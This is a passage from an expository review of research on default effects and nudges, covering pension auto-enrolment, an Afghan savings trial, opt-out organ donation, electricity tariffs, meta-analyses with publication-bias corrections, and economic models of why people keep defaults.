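Suppose an employee earns $30,000 a year and contributes 4 percent of it for two years, and her employer adds another 2 percent. Her statements show 6 percent going in. If she leaves before any of the match has vested, she loses the match and has about $2,500. Departing employees with balances of this size cash out around half of the money on average. The method subtracts that share, which leaves a contribution rate of about 2 percent.

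*Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, gives the estimates from the first version of the study, in August 2024. The starting figures assume that first-year behaviour continues, and they ignore withdrawals and lost employer matches.

| Policy | Firms | Effect projected from the first year | Effect after all adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
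| Automatic enrolment alone | 4 | 2.2% of income | 0.6% of income |
| Auto-escalation added to automatic enrolment | 2 | 1.8% of income | 0.3% of income |
| Both at once | 3 | 3.5% of income | 0.8% of income |

*Nudges and Retirement Saving* (2024), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives the same final figures. In the December version, Choi and colleagues lowered the figure for auto-escalation to 0.2 percent and left the other two unchanged.

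Beshears and colleagues break down the fall for automatic enrolment alone. Using five years of behaviour instead of one lowers the estimate from 2.2 to 1.8 percent of income, because employees under opt-in catch up. Subtracting unvested matches lowers it to 1.5 percent, and subtracting withdrawals lowers it to 0.6 percent. Withdrawals account for more than half of the total fall.

At individual firms, a large effect on enrolment can produce a small effect on saving. At one firm, automatic enrolment raised participation by 72 percentage points in the fourth month. But the default contribution rate was only 2 percent, so total contributions, including the employer match, rose by 1.6 percent of income. About a fifth of new staff had already left. At another firm, with a 5 percent default, the gap in contributions between automatically enrolled employees and others shrank from 2.3 percent of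 income to 0.6 percent within a year. The automatically enrolled employees were still more likely to participate, so the default had probably lowered the contributions of some who would have saved more without it.

Job changes matter because they are common. Between 43 and 90 percent of new employees left within five years, depending on the firm. Someone who moves between two firms with auto-escalation goes back to the lowest contribution rate, and people also take money out when they leave. During the study period, an employer could close a departing employee's account without her consent if it held less than $1,000, and send her a cheque. Nearly all the money in such accounts left the retirement system. People with $10,000 to $20,000 cashed out about 35 percent of their balances. The average across the firms was 42 percent, and it was 9 points higher for employees under the automatic policies,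 largely because more of them left with small balances.

At the five firms that used auto-escalation, only 40 percent of the employees still working there accepted the first increase. In a larger set of 21 plans, 43 percent accepted the first increase, 36 percent the second and 29 percent the third. Earlier researchers had estimated acceptance at about 85 percent, but mostly by counting people who had not opted out before the first increase was due, without observing whether their contributions then rose.

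For the 40 percent figure, Choi and colleagues counted employees as accepting only if their contribution rates rose, so the other 60 percent includes anyone already at or above the plan's maximum for escalation. At one firm, 17 percent of all employees accepted, but 43 percent of those below the maximum did. At two others, only 31 percent of those below the maximum accepted. Acceptance was higher, at 60 to 63 percent, in plans run by the investment company Vanguard. When Choi and colleagues substituted Vanguard's rates, the effect rose to 0.9 percent of income for escalation alone and 1.1 percent for both policies together, still far below the early projections. Many of the employees who accepted would apparently have raised their contributions anyway, since the earlier hires, who had no automatic increases, raised theirs almost as fast.

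An effect of 0.6 percent of income is small, but it amounts to 19 percent of what the comparison employees saved. Escalation alone added only 4 percent. The researchers correctly counted every withdrawal as a loss to retirement saving, but a person between jobs may need the money more than they will at 70. The sample is small and perhaps unusual, because the researchers could use only nine of the 86 policy changes they identified. They also had to assume that people would behave the same way in every later job and that each later employer would offer the same kind of plan.

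Larger datasets give similar results. Choukhmane's *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (2025) uses records from more than 100 American plans and a British survey. Automatic enrolment had a strong effect after 12 months but only a modest one on average savings after 36. It still made savings significantly less unequal, which average savings don't show. Choi and colleagues found a similar effect at the firms that introduced automatic enrolment alone, where it reduced the share of employees saving nothing by 25 percentage points before withdrawals and 12 points after them.

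Extra pension savings may also come partly from borrowing. When Britain made automatic enrolment compulsory, the government randomly assigned starting dates to employers with fewer than 30 staff. Beshears and colleagues report that each month of enrolment added £32 to £38 to an employee's pension and £7 to debts such as credit cards and personal loans. This debt offset about a fifth of the new pension saving. But loan defaults fell slightly, so the extra debt does not seem to have pushed people into financial trouble.

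### A randomised trial in Afghanistan

Pension records show what people did but seldom why. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, studied both in an experiment with 949 employees of Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator. Roshan, which already paid its staff through their phones, gave each of them a savings account that took money directly from their pay. A lottery set the default contribution at 0 or 5 percent of salary, and employees could change it at any time to anything from 0 to 10 percent. A separate lottery set the match on their contributions at 0, 25 or 50 percent. Employees could withdraw their own money whenever they liked, but lost the match if they did so within six months.

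After two months, 28 percent of employees with the 0 percent default were contributing, compared with 68 percent of those with the 5 percent default, an effect of 40 percentage points.

| Employer's match | Contributing, 0% default | Contributing, 5% default | Average rate, 0% default | Average rate, 5% default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 48% | 0.03% of salary | 2.4% of salary |
| 25% | 27% | 71% | 2.6% of salary | 4.8% of salary |
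| 50% | 57% | 86% | 5.5% of salary | 6.2% of salary |

Blumenstock and colleagues equate the default's effect on participation with that of a 50 percent match. This slightly overstates the effect, since the default alone got 48 percent of employees to contribute and the match alone got 57 percent. The default's effect on the amount saved was only about that of a 25 percent match. Among employees who had the 50 percent match, the default raised participation by 29 percentage points but left the average contribution almost unchanged. Most of those who signed up on their own chose the 10 percent maximum, whereas many of those with the 5 percent default stayed at 5, so the default seems to have kept some people from saving more.

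The experiment also tested why people stayed. Employees probably did not take the default as a recommendation, because they knew that a lottery had set their rate. Only 6 of 472 actively chose 5 percent, and when the researchers asked people why they had not changed their rate, nobody mentioned the employer's advice. Switching also took little effort, since a call, text message or email to the human resources department was enough. But only a little over 70 percent of employees in a survey knew that they could change their rate by calling, so confusion about the procedure may have kept some of the others from switching.

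By the end of February almost everyone who was going to switch had done so, and the researchers began trying to get the rest to switch. Of the 224 employees who received a text message reminding them of their current rate and the number to call, 6 switched. A monthly phone survey about employees' finances had even less effect, with 3 switches among 441 people. Forgetfulness therefore explains little of the remaining default effect.

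A financial consultation worked better. A member of the human resources staff offered to explain the account, calculate what the employee would have under different contribution rates and change the rate during the call. Of the 469 employees assigned to receive this offer, 54 switched, nearly all of them to a higher rate. Most of those 54 had asked for help with the calculations. About half of the employees who asked for it switched, compared with 7 of the 200 who took the consultation without it. Employees were randomly assigned to receive the offer but chose whether to ask for the calculations, so those who asked may already have been thinking of switching.

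The researchers also measured *present bias*, a tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits. A person with this bias may plan to work out her savings next week, then put it off again when next week comes. To measure it, the researchers had employees make real choices between earlier and later payments. Employees near the top of the range were about 9 percentage points more likely to keep the default than those near the bottom. The relationship was weak for individuals, with present bias accounting for only about 1 percent of the variation in who kept the default.

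Blumenstock and colleagues conclude that much of the default effect comes from the mental work of planning, combined with a tendency to put that work off. This fits their evidence better than the other explanations, but nearly nine in ten of the employees assigned the consultation did not switch during it, and some may have been content with their rate. The conclusion also seems to conflict with the laboratory test by van Gestel and colleagues, in which an extra mental burden did not make people keep defaults more often. The two results are compatible if being distracted while choosing affects people less than the prospect of having to work out a budget.

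After six months Roshan ended the matches and required every employee to say whether to continue. Half of those who had started with the 5 percent default said yes, compared with 40 percent of the others. In the group that had started with neither a default contribution nor a match, only 1 of 161 employees had signed up during the first two pay periods, but 34 percent now chose to contribute. They had had six months to learn about the account, so the increase may not be due only to the requirement to choose. Even so, the 1 percent sign-up rate was a poor guide to how many people were willing to save.

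Participation fell steeply once the matches ended, but employees who had started with the 5 percent default still had larger balances two years after the launch. The survey answers were too imprecise to show whether these employees were richer overall. There was no sign that they had cut their other savings or spent less on food, but also no sign that their total savings had grown.

### Organ donation: from presumed consent to transplants

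The organ-donor questionnaire measured whether people ticked a box. A country that moves from opt-in to opt-out changes something similar, because from the day the law takes effect, it presumes the consent of everyone who has not registered a decision. England made this change in May 2020. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (2026) reports that, of potential donors whose registration status was known in 2025, 37 percent had opted in and about 3 percent had opted out, so the law could presume the consent of roughly the other 60 percent.

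A transplant requires more than presumed consent. The person must die in circumstances that allow donation, and few do. In 2017, hospital staff in England audited 28,507 deaths and identified 6,226 potential donors. Under the "soft" form of opt-out that England and Wales adopted, nurses still approach the family, who can refuse. The hospital also needs specialist staff and intensive-care beds.

Wales adopted a soft opt-out system for organ donation in December 2015. *Process evaluation of specialist nurse implementation of a soft opt-out organ donation system in Wales* (2019) reports that 61.0 percent of potential donor cases ended in consent over the next 18 months, compared with 45.8 percent in 2014/15. Some of this increase may have had causes other than the new default. The 2014/15 rate was unusually low, and consent also rose over a similar period in the rest of the United Kingdom, which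 still had opt-in, from 58.6 to 63.1 percent.

*Qualitative Content and Discourse Analysis Comparing the Current Consent Systems for Deceased Organ Donation in Spain and England* (2024) reports that consent rates in England had not risen by 2024. O'Neill, Thomas and colleagues (2024) note in *Trends in organ donation in England, Scotland and Wales* that the early effect of England's opt-out law is hard to assess because it came into force during the first months of the pandemic. Spain has a similar legal framework but far more donors, so the default can't explain the difference between the two countries.

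The Dutch figures are more favourable to opt-out. Families agreed to donation in 60 percent of cases in 2021 and 56 percent in 2025, compared with a peak of 48 percent under opt-in. The new law may well have helped, although the rate has since fallen, and governments often introduce publicity and staff training alongside such a law. Dallacker and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, followed Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales before and after they switched to opt-out and found no increase in the number of deceased donors. *What Does the Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019 in England Tell Us ...?* (2024) similarly concludes that legislation alone makes little or no discernible long-term difference.

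Opt-out organ donation laws look more effective in comparisons between countries than in studies of countries that changed their law. *Deceased by default* (2021) reports 7.1 more kidney transplants from deceased donors per million people under opt-out than under opt-in, and 4.4 more liver transplants. Countries with opt-out laws may also have better-organised transplant services, so the law may not be the cause. Deaths among people waiting for a kidney, liver or heart did not differ significantly between the two systems. Deaths among people waiting for a lung did, by 0.3 per million.

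Living donors may explain part of this, since a healthy person can give a kidney. *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?* (2025) notes that countries with opt-in laws have more living kidney transplants. If people in opt-out countries assume that deceased donors will meet the need, fewer may donate while alive, which could offset some of the gain from the default. But opt-in countries may instead have built up living donation because they lacked deceased donors.

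### Electricity tariffs

Electricity companies can set a default tariff and then read the meter to see whether customers behave differently. *Default Effects and Follow-On Behaviour* (Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues, 2021) reports a large randomised trial of this kind in Sacramento, California. The tariffs charged more for electricity at times of high demand and less at other times. About a fifth of households took such a tariff when they had to ask for it, while more than nine tenths kept it when it was the default.

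More than 70 percent of households were therefore followers of the default. They cut their electricity use at expensive times during the two summers of the trial, so they had not simply failed to notice the new prices. Each of them cut it by less than a typical household that had asked for the tariff, so the default changed electricity use much less than it changed enrolment. But there were so many followers that total use at peak times still fell further under opt-out than under opt-in.

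Once a customer is on a green tariff, the supplier buys renewable electricity for her every month without any further action on her part. Pension saving, by contrast, can be interrupted when an employee changes jobs, and a family can object to organ donation even when consent is presumed. Liebe, Gewinner and Diekmann (2021), in *Large and persistent effects of green energy defaults in the household and business sectors*, studied Swiss suppliers that made a slightly more expensive green tariff the default. About 80 percent of customers kept it, and the effect lasted for at least four years.

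## Pooled studies: how large the average default effect is

The default effects described so far range from −23 percentage points, among parents offered a vaccine for their sons, to more than 70, among Sacramento households offered a new electricity tariff. A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many studies into one average, usually giving more weight to more precise studies. Researchers often convert the results to a common unit, *Cohen's d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals within a group vary.

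For a choice between two options, researchers can calculate *d* from two percentages. If *p* is the share of people who end up with an option when it is the default, and *q* is the share who do when it is not, one common formula is

*d* = 2 arcsin √*p* − 2 arcsin √*q*

The number of percentage points that a given *d* represents depends on how many people choose the option under opt-in.

| *d* | Opt-out share if 10% choose it under opt-in | Opt-out share if 40% do | Opt-out share if 80% do |
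|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 14% | 46% | 85% |
| 0.23 | 18% | 51% | 88% |
| 0.43 | 26% | 61% | 94% |
| 0.68 | 38% | 73% | 98% |

By this formula, the 40-point effect Johnson and Goldstein found with the organ-donor question in 2003 equals a *d* of 0.86, and the 11-point effect Chandrashekar and colleagues found with the same question equals 0.24.

### The average for defaults

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 comparisons of opt-out with opt-in, covering 73,675 people. The average effect size (*d*) was 0.68, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83. In the 38 comparisons where people had a yes-or-no choice, the default effect averaged 27 percentage points.

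The results varied widely. In 46 of the 58 comparisons the default had a statistically significant positive effect, in ten it had no significant effect, and in two it had a significant negative one. Chance differences between samples accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation. Nearly two thirds of the variation was among studies in the same article, so the same researchers could get very different results from one study to the next.

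Some defaults backfire. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a colonoscopy study in which some people received a ready-made appointment by post and others had to book their own. Attendance was 22 percent lower among those sent an appointment, perhaps because people who book for themselves choose a time that suits them.

Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for features associated with larger effects. Defaults in purchasing decisions had a *d* about 0.9 higher than other defaults, and defaults in environmental decisions had a *d* about 0.6 lower. Choosing a green electricity tariff can count as both, so this result does not contradict the high take-up in the Swiss field study. The researchers suggest that people may have weaker preferences about purchases than about the environment. In Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not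 the Same by Default*, they give choosing a search engine as an example of a decision people care little about, but they did not test this.

Two trained coders also rated how each default was likely to work. Effects were larger when people would probably see the default as an implied recommendation (by about 0.3 in *d* for each step on a scale from 0 to 2) or as something they already had (also by about 0.3). The difficulty of leaving the default made no detectable difference, but this difficulty varied little across the studies. It can vary a great deal elsewhere. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement.

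These patterns are suggestive at best. The coders were guessing at people's thoughts from descriptions of the studies, and 58 results are few for testing a dozen possible influences. The links with environmental decisions and with already having the option fell just short of statistical significance under a different method of calculation. After all the adjustments, chance still accounted for only about 8 percent of the remaining variation. Default effects did not differ detectably between field and laboratory studies, or between choices with and without real financial consequences. The pool therefore does not settle whether hypothetical choices exaggerate or understate default effects.

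Decision time may also explain some of the variation. When White and colleagues pooled their four experiments with four pilot studies, quick decisions still favored the default.

### Results that never reach print

An average of published studies is too high if researchers or journals tend to leave out disappointing results, a problem known as *publication bias*. Suppose a nudge has a true *d* of 0.2, and many teams each test it on 100 people, half of them in a control group. A study this small reaches statistical significance only if its estimate is above about 0.39. About 17 teams in 100 will be lucky enough to get such a result, and their estimates will average 0.5. If all of these results are published but only a tenth of the others are, the published average will be 0.38, nearly twice the true effect.

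Statisticians can try to use the published results to correct for weak results that weren't published. In a *selection model*, they estimate how much less likely weak results are to be published, partly from a shortage of results that just miss statistical significance. They then give extra weight to the weak results that were published. In another method, they check whether small studies report larger effects than big ones and, if so, estimate what a study with no sampling error would find.

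Jachimowicz and colleagues also used a simpler check called *trim and fill*, which assumes that unbiased results would scatter evenly on both sides of the average and fills in any that seem to be missing. It added eight hypothetical studies and raised the average *d* from 0.68 to 0.80, which would mean that studies with large effects were going unpublished. The researchers suggest that people don't bother to report another success for an effect already believed to be strong. They also warn that such checks are less reliable when results vary as much as these do.

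Their search for studies ended in May 2017, so the pool includes the 2002 experiment on consent to further health surveys and the 2003 organ-donor experiment, but not the later repeats of both, which had weaker results. Adding these two repeats to the 58 studies would lower the average, but not by much.

### The dispute over nudges in general

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled more than 200 studies of many kinds of nudges. It first reported an average effect of *d* = 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. In the original version, defaults had the largest average effect of the nine techniques compared, at 0.62, and the weakest technique averaged 0.30.

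The researchers found signs of publication bias, which may have inflated the overall average. Correcting for moderate bias would lower the average to 0.31, and correcting for severe bias would lower it to 0.08. They thought the pattern of results only partly supported severe bias, so they kept the uncorrected figure as their main finding.

In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), Maier, Bartoš and colleagues replied that the bias was severe by the usual standard. They applied several versions of both correction methods and gave more weight to the versions that best predicted the data. They did this with all the results, then with only the most precise result from each study.

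| Kind of nudge | Average *d* before correction | After correction, all results | After correction, most precise results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Structure: how options are arranged, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Information, such as nutrition labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

For information and assistance, the corrected evidence favors an average effect of zero. For structure, Maier and colleagues call the evidence undecided, because the plausible range runs from zero to 0.43 or 0.49, depending on which results they included. Structure includes defaults but also other changes, such as altering the range of options, and they did not estimate the effect of defaults separately. Their correction therefore gives good reason to doubt that the average default effect is as high as 0.6 or 0.7, but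 it cannot show how much lower it is.

Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections on the same data and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. Yet they named defaults as an exception to their title. As support they cited Jachimowicz and colleagues, whose average had not gone through any correction as demanding as those of Maier and colleagues. Large field trials are better support. The default effects in the Afghan and Sacramento trials are far too large to be lucky results from small samples. (Publication bias could still make such trials a poor guide to the average, if similar trials with weak results went unpublished.)

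The correction models also assume that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. About 91 percent of the estimates collected by Mertens and colleagues are positive, and Bakdash and Marusich, in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, attribute the scarcity of negative results largely to publication bias. If effects are symmetric and the average is close to zero, there must be almost as many harmful nudges as helpful ones, and most of the harmful ones must be unpublished. But Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that most nudges may instead do almost nothing while a few do a lot, in which case hardly any studies need be missing. The published results alone cannot show which explanation is right.

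Replication Index also calculates the average among only those nudges whose true effect is positive, which is 0.26 under the model that Maier and colleagues used and 0.44 under another. These figures are less encouraging than they look because they exclude every nudge with a zero or negative effect. If true effects were centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, roughly as in the second model, the positive half would still average 0.40. Someone planning a new nudge doesn't know in advance whether its effect will be positive.

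Replication Index also shows how misleading *d* can be. One of the largest values in the pool, 3.08, comes from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Many customers ate everything on the plate, so the amounts they ate varied little, and dividing by that small variation produced a very large *d*. When the same researchers counted calories for the whole meal, *d* was about 0.8.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objected to both the original average and the corrected one because the pooled studies were so different. Maier and colleagues agreed in their *Rejoinder* on Bayesian Spectacles that these differences were important. They had already written in their paper that some nudges might work even if the average was zero.

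### Every trial from two government units

The surest way to avoid publication bias is to find every trial, published or not. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) used the records of two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. It compared 126 of the units' randomised trials, covering 23 million people, with 26 trials from academic journals. The academic nudges raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points, and the government nudges raised it by 1.4.

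Small samples and selective publication explain much of the gap between academic and government results. The typical academic nudge was tested on 484 people and the typical government one on about 10,000. In the 2020 version of the study, DellaVigna and Linos estimated that academic trials without a significant result had about a one in ten chance of being written up and published. In the final version, they attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. A single doubtful paper also inflated the academic average. It reported that telling shoppers organic bananas cost the same as ordinary ones raised the organic share from 25 to 76 percent. Data Colada calculates that the academic average falls from 8.7 percentage points to 6.4 without this paper.

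Neither average applies to defaults. The two units had tested default changes in only one trial, and DellaVigna and Linos excluded it so that the remaining nudges would be comparable. They also excluded default changes from the academic trials. Most of the government nudges were changes to letters and emails, such as simpler wording or a reminder. Institutional constraints usually kept the units from changing defaults. The 1.4 points are therefore a good estimate of what a better letter achieves, but weak evidence about what happens when an agency changes the outcome for people who never reply.

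### Estimates since 2024

Newer pooled studies mostly confirm that published averages for nudges are too high. In their 2025 review, Szaszi and colleagues report an average *d* of 0.23 for nudge studies whose researchers registered their plans in advance. This is about half the figure Mertens and colleagues found, even without correcting for publication bias.

Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, combined 269 meta-analyses on health, finance and sustainability, including some of financial incentives. The average effect was 0.17 before correction and 0.06 after. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, summarises another analysis, which combined 14 meta-analyses of nudging and found an average effect statistically indistinguishable from zero after correction. The researchers who ran it rated most of the 14 as low or critically low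 in quality, and combining poor meta-analyses does not remove their flaws.

Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reached a similar result for climate measures that offer no financial reward. Yet making a green tariff the default kept Swiss customers on it for at least four years. An average close to zero across many measures can include a large effect from one of them.

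### What an average can tell the designer of one setting

For someone choosing the default for a single setting, 27 percentage points is a reasonable first guess, though probably a high one, and the range around it matters more. In their 2025 review, Szaszi and colleagues describe a test of the 2003 organ-donor experiment on 11 groups of participants. The default had a significant effect in 10 of them, but *d* varied from about 0.2 to 0.9, or from roughly 10 percentage points to more than 40. The original 40-point result and the 11-point repeat both fall within this range, so the difference between them may be due as much to who answered as to any change since 2003.

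A designer who relies on the average may also plan too small a test. With a true *d* of 0.68, about 34 people per group give an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. If the true effect is only the 11 points found in the repeat, a test of that size will detect it about one time in six, and the designer may wrongly conclude that the default makes no difference. An 80 percent chance would then take about 280 people per group, still a small number for most software companies.

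As in the diagnostic-data example, even a precise estimate of the default effect would not show which setting people want. Jachimowicz and colleagues used only the opt-in and opt-out groups from each study, so their average has the same limitation. They recommend that future studies add a group that has to make an active choice.

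## Economic models of staying with a default and of choosing the best one

Two people can keep the same default for the same length of time and lose very different amounts. Economic models relate a person's reason for staying with a default to how much she loses by staying, which helps identify the least harmful default. The same example can illustrate the three simplest models. A phone contract includes an insurance add-on that costs $1 a week, and the customer does not want it. Cancelling would require a long phone call, which she would pay $10 to avoid.

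### Switching cost

In the simplest model, a person leaves a default if the gain exceeds the switching cost. Cancelling the add-on saves the customer $1 for every week left on her contract but takes effort she values at $10, so she cancels if more than ten weeks remain. With eight weeks left, she is right to keep it, because cancelling would save her only $8. Someone who behaves like this never loses more than the switching cost by staying, however bad the default is.

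Some delay can be sensible too. In a model by Carroll and colleagues, the effort of switching varies from one period to the next, so waiting for a quiet week can be worthwhile. Suppose the effort of the call is equivalent to losing between $5 and $15, depending on the week, and the customer's contract has no end date. Her best plan is to cancel in the first week when the effort is below about $9.50. Her effort and lost money then average about $8.50 in total, compared with $10 if she cancelled at once.

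### Present bias

Present bias, the extra weight on immediate costs that Blumenstock and colleagues measured in Afghanistan, can turn a short delay into a permanent one. Let *c* be the effort of switching, *L* the loss from each week of waiting, and *b* the weight, below 1, that the person gives to anything in the future. Acting now costs *c*. Waiting costs *L* now and the same effort next week, which feels like only *bc*. She postpones whenever

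*L* + *bc* < *c*

If *c* is $10, *L* is $1 and *b* is 0.7, waiting costs $8 and acting now costs $10, so she waits. The comparison is the same every week, and after a year of waiting she has lost $52 to avoid $10 of effort.

Economists would call this customer *naive* because every week she expects to make the call the next week. A customer who knew her own habits would realise that putting it off once might mean putting it off for a month. She would tolerate a delay of three weeks at most, since by her present reckoning three weeks costs 9.4 and four weeks costs 10.1. Much of the harm to the naive customer therefore comes from her mistaken forecast.

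The condition is equivalent to *L* < (1 − *b*)*c*, so in this example the naive customer puts up with any loss below $3 a week. An add-on at $2.90 a week would cost her about $150 in a year. She would cancel one at $3.10 immediately, which takes effort equivalent to $10, so she would be better off with the more expensive add-on.

### Inattention

In the third model, people don't weigh anything until they notice that there is a choice. If a share *a* of them notices each week, the share who still have not noticed after *t* weeks is

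(1 − *a*)^*t*

If each person has a 2 percent chance of noticing the add-on each week, 35 percent will not have noticed it after a year. The size of the loss does not appear in the formula, so a charge of $20 a week would go unnoticed for as long as a charge of $1. The formula also uses the same chance of noticing for everyone. If some people check their bills and others never do, the number who keep the add-on falls quickly at first and then levels off, because those who remain are mostly people who never check.

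### Reminders, deadlines and easier switching

The three models predict different responses to the same change.

| Change | Switching cost | Present bias (naive) | Inattention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reminder | No effect, since people have already weighed the choice | Little effect, since they already intend to switch later | Large effect |
| A deadline | Little effect, except that people can't wait for a quiet week | Large effect | None, unless a notice draws attention to it |
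| Easier switching | People switch if their gain exceeds the new, lower cost | People switch once the effort is low enough to stop them postponing | No effect on those who have not noticed |
| A worse default | More people switch | More people switch | No effect |

Halving the effort of cancelling from $10 to $5 doesn't get the naive customer to act, because waiting would cost her only $4.50. She acts only when the effort falls below $3.33. A deadline works better. If this were her last chance to cancel for a year, waiting would cost her $1 now and 0.7 × $51 later, or $36.70 in all, so she would make the call.

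Pension records give a rough test of these predictions. Carroll and colleagues studied 1,503 employees who were not in their company's plan and received a survey about retirement saving, which asked, among other things, when they meant to join. Over the next four months, 3.7 percent of the 1,380 who did not reply joined, compared with 3.3 percent of the 123 who replied and had therefore certainly thought about the plan. Only four of those who replied joined, and employees chose whether to reply, but the text-message reminders in Afghanistan had about as little effect.

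Deadlines and easier forms had larger effects. At the firm that gave new staff 30 days to return a form, enrolment three months after hiring was 28 percentage points higher than under the opt-in system that followed. Employees who had to decide started at about the same average contribution rate that later recruits reached after 30 months. Savings rose only among the bottom half of employees, since the biggest savers signed up early under either system. In another scheme, employees could join by signing a postcard with a contribution rate and a mix of investments already filled in. The postcard and a similar web form raised participation by 10 to 25 percentage points.

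Present bias fits these results better than a fixed switching cost does, but the tests do not rule out other explanations. The 30-day form also presented the choice to everyone, and human resources staff followed up with those who did not return it, so it could have worked by overcoming inattention. The firm also replaced its paper forms with a telephone line when it dropped the deadline. The postcard spared people the work of choosing investments as well as the paperwork.

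### When a poor default is better than a good one

An employer who can't tell what each employee wants may have to set one default contribution rate for all of them. Carroll and colleagues look for the rate that minimizes total losses, counting the effort of switching and the money lost by waiting. They leave out the extra weight that employees give to the present, a bias that employees in the model know they have. The loss from each period of waiting grows with the square of the gap between the default and the employee's ideal rate. With one set of illustrative numbers, their equations give the following expected losses, where 1 is the average effort of choosing.

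| Gap between default and ideal rate | Loss without present bias | Loss if *b* is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percentage points | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 5 percentage points | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 7 percentage points | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| 9 percentage points | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| 12 percentage points | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When everyone must choose immediately, the average loss is 1. Employees without present bias never do worse than that when they are free to wait. Those with present bias do worse if the default is 7 or 9 points from their ideal, because that gap is large enough to hurt them but too small to make them act at once. At 12 points they act at once and lose less. The differences are small here, but they grow as *b* falls.

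The best policy depends on how strong the bias is and how much employees' ideal saving rates differ. If the bias is weak and most employees want similar rates, a default in the middle of the range is best. If the bias is fairly weak but ideal rates differ widely, the best default can be near one end of the range, which Carroll and colleagues call an *offset default*. Employees whose ideal rate is close to the default can wait for a convenient time to switch, and those whose ideal is far from it switch immediately. Ordinary opt-in enrolment, which has a default of zero, acts as an offset default if many employees do not want to save and the others want to save a lot. If the bias is strong, active choice is best even when ideal rates differ only a little. In the model, an active choice is equivalent to a default so unattractive that nobody would keep it.

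The case for active choice is even stronger when people are naive about their procrastination, as Carroll and colleagues note in an earlier version of the paper, but weaker when people don't know what suits them. Employees seem to have a reasonable idea of how much to contribute. In one survey, their average ideal was 14 percent of pay, close to what many advisers recommend, and two thirds said they were saving too little. They know less about investments. Madrian and Shea found that after the company they studied began enrolling new staff automatically, even employees whom the change did not affect moved money toward the default fund, apparently taking it as advice. Carroll and colleagues therefore suggest asking employees to pick a contribution rate while giving them a default fund.

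### Whether the cost of switching is real

All this assumes that the planner knows why people stay. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, ask what to do when she does not. They start from what an observer can infer. A person leaves the default *d* for her preferred option *x*\* if

*u*(*x*\*) − *u*(*d*) > *γ*

where *u* is how much she values an option, and *γ* is the *as-if cost*, the switching cost that would explain her behaviour. Only a share *π* of that cost is a real loss to her if she switches. The rest is a mistake, or an artefact of describing her behaviour as a response to costs.

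The value of *π* depends on why people stay with the default. If they stay because switching takes effort, and they judge that effort correctly, *π* is 1. In a simple model of present bias, *π* equals *b*, the weight a person puts on the future. A person with a weight of 0.7 who faces $10 of effort acts as if switching cost $14.29, of which $10, or 70 percent, is real. If people stay from pure status quo bias, or because they never noticed the choice, *π* is 0. It is also 0 for the naive customer, who acts as if the phone call took unlimited effort.

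Suppose an employee would gain $50 by leaving a default but acts as if leaving cost $200. Making her choose leaves her $40 better off if the real cost is $10, but $150 worse off if the whole $200 is real. She behaves the same way in both cases. Goldin and Reck prove in general that forcing people to choose is the best possible policy if *π*, the share of the apparent cost that is real, is low enough for everyone, and the worst if *π* is high enough.

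They then apply the model to the records of a pension plan, where the as-if cost is about $2,000 for the median employee. If less than 8 percent of that cost, or about $160, is real, the employer should make people choose. If more is real, it should set the default at the contribution rate that the fewest employees opt out of, which at this firm was the lowest rate that earned the full employer match. Filling in a pension form surely costs most people less than $2,000 of effort, but it is hard to say whether it costs less than $160 when worry and reading time are included.

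In 2015, Douglas Bernheim, Andrey Fradkin and Igor Popov had estimated, more reassuringly, that the best pension default was much the same under several models of why people stay. Goldin and Reck think this is because the three did not consider simply removing the default. If the employer must choose among ordinary defaults, and employees' preferences are reasonably regular, the reason people stay has little effect on which default is best. Bernheim and his colleagues did consider taxing people who keep the default, and they pointed out that this could do great harm if some people kept the default despite the tax.

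Goldin and Reck's result also partly supports the rule Goldin criticised, which is to pick the default that the fewest people leave. The rule gives the best default when switching costs are mostly real and unrelated to what people want, when a rate above a person's ideal is as bad as one equally far below it, and when people's ideals cluster symmetrically around a single value. The invented example of diagnostic data in the first section does not meet the last condition.

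People may also choose badly when they make an active choice. If employees save too little for reasons unrelated to the default, the best policy shifts away from active choice and toward a fairly high default savings rate. The planner then needs to know what is good for people as well as what they would choose.

### Inferring what followers want

To judge a default, an employer needs some estimate of people's preferences. An earlier paper by Goldin and Reck, which supplied the pension estimates in the first section, gets one from the people whom the default does not influence. Let *p* be the share who join the plan when joining is the default, and *q* the share who join when it is not. As in the diagnostic-data example, *q* would join either way and 1 − *p* would stay out either way, so among these consistent choosers the share who prefer to be in the plan is

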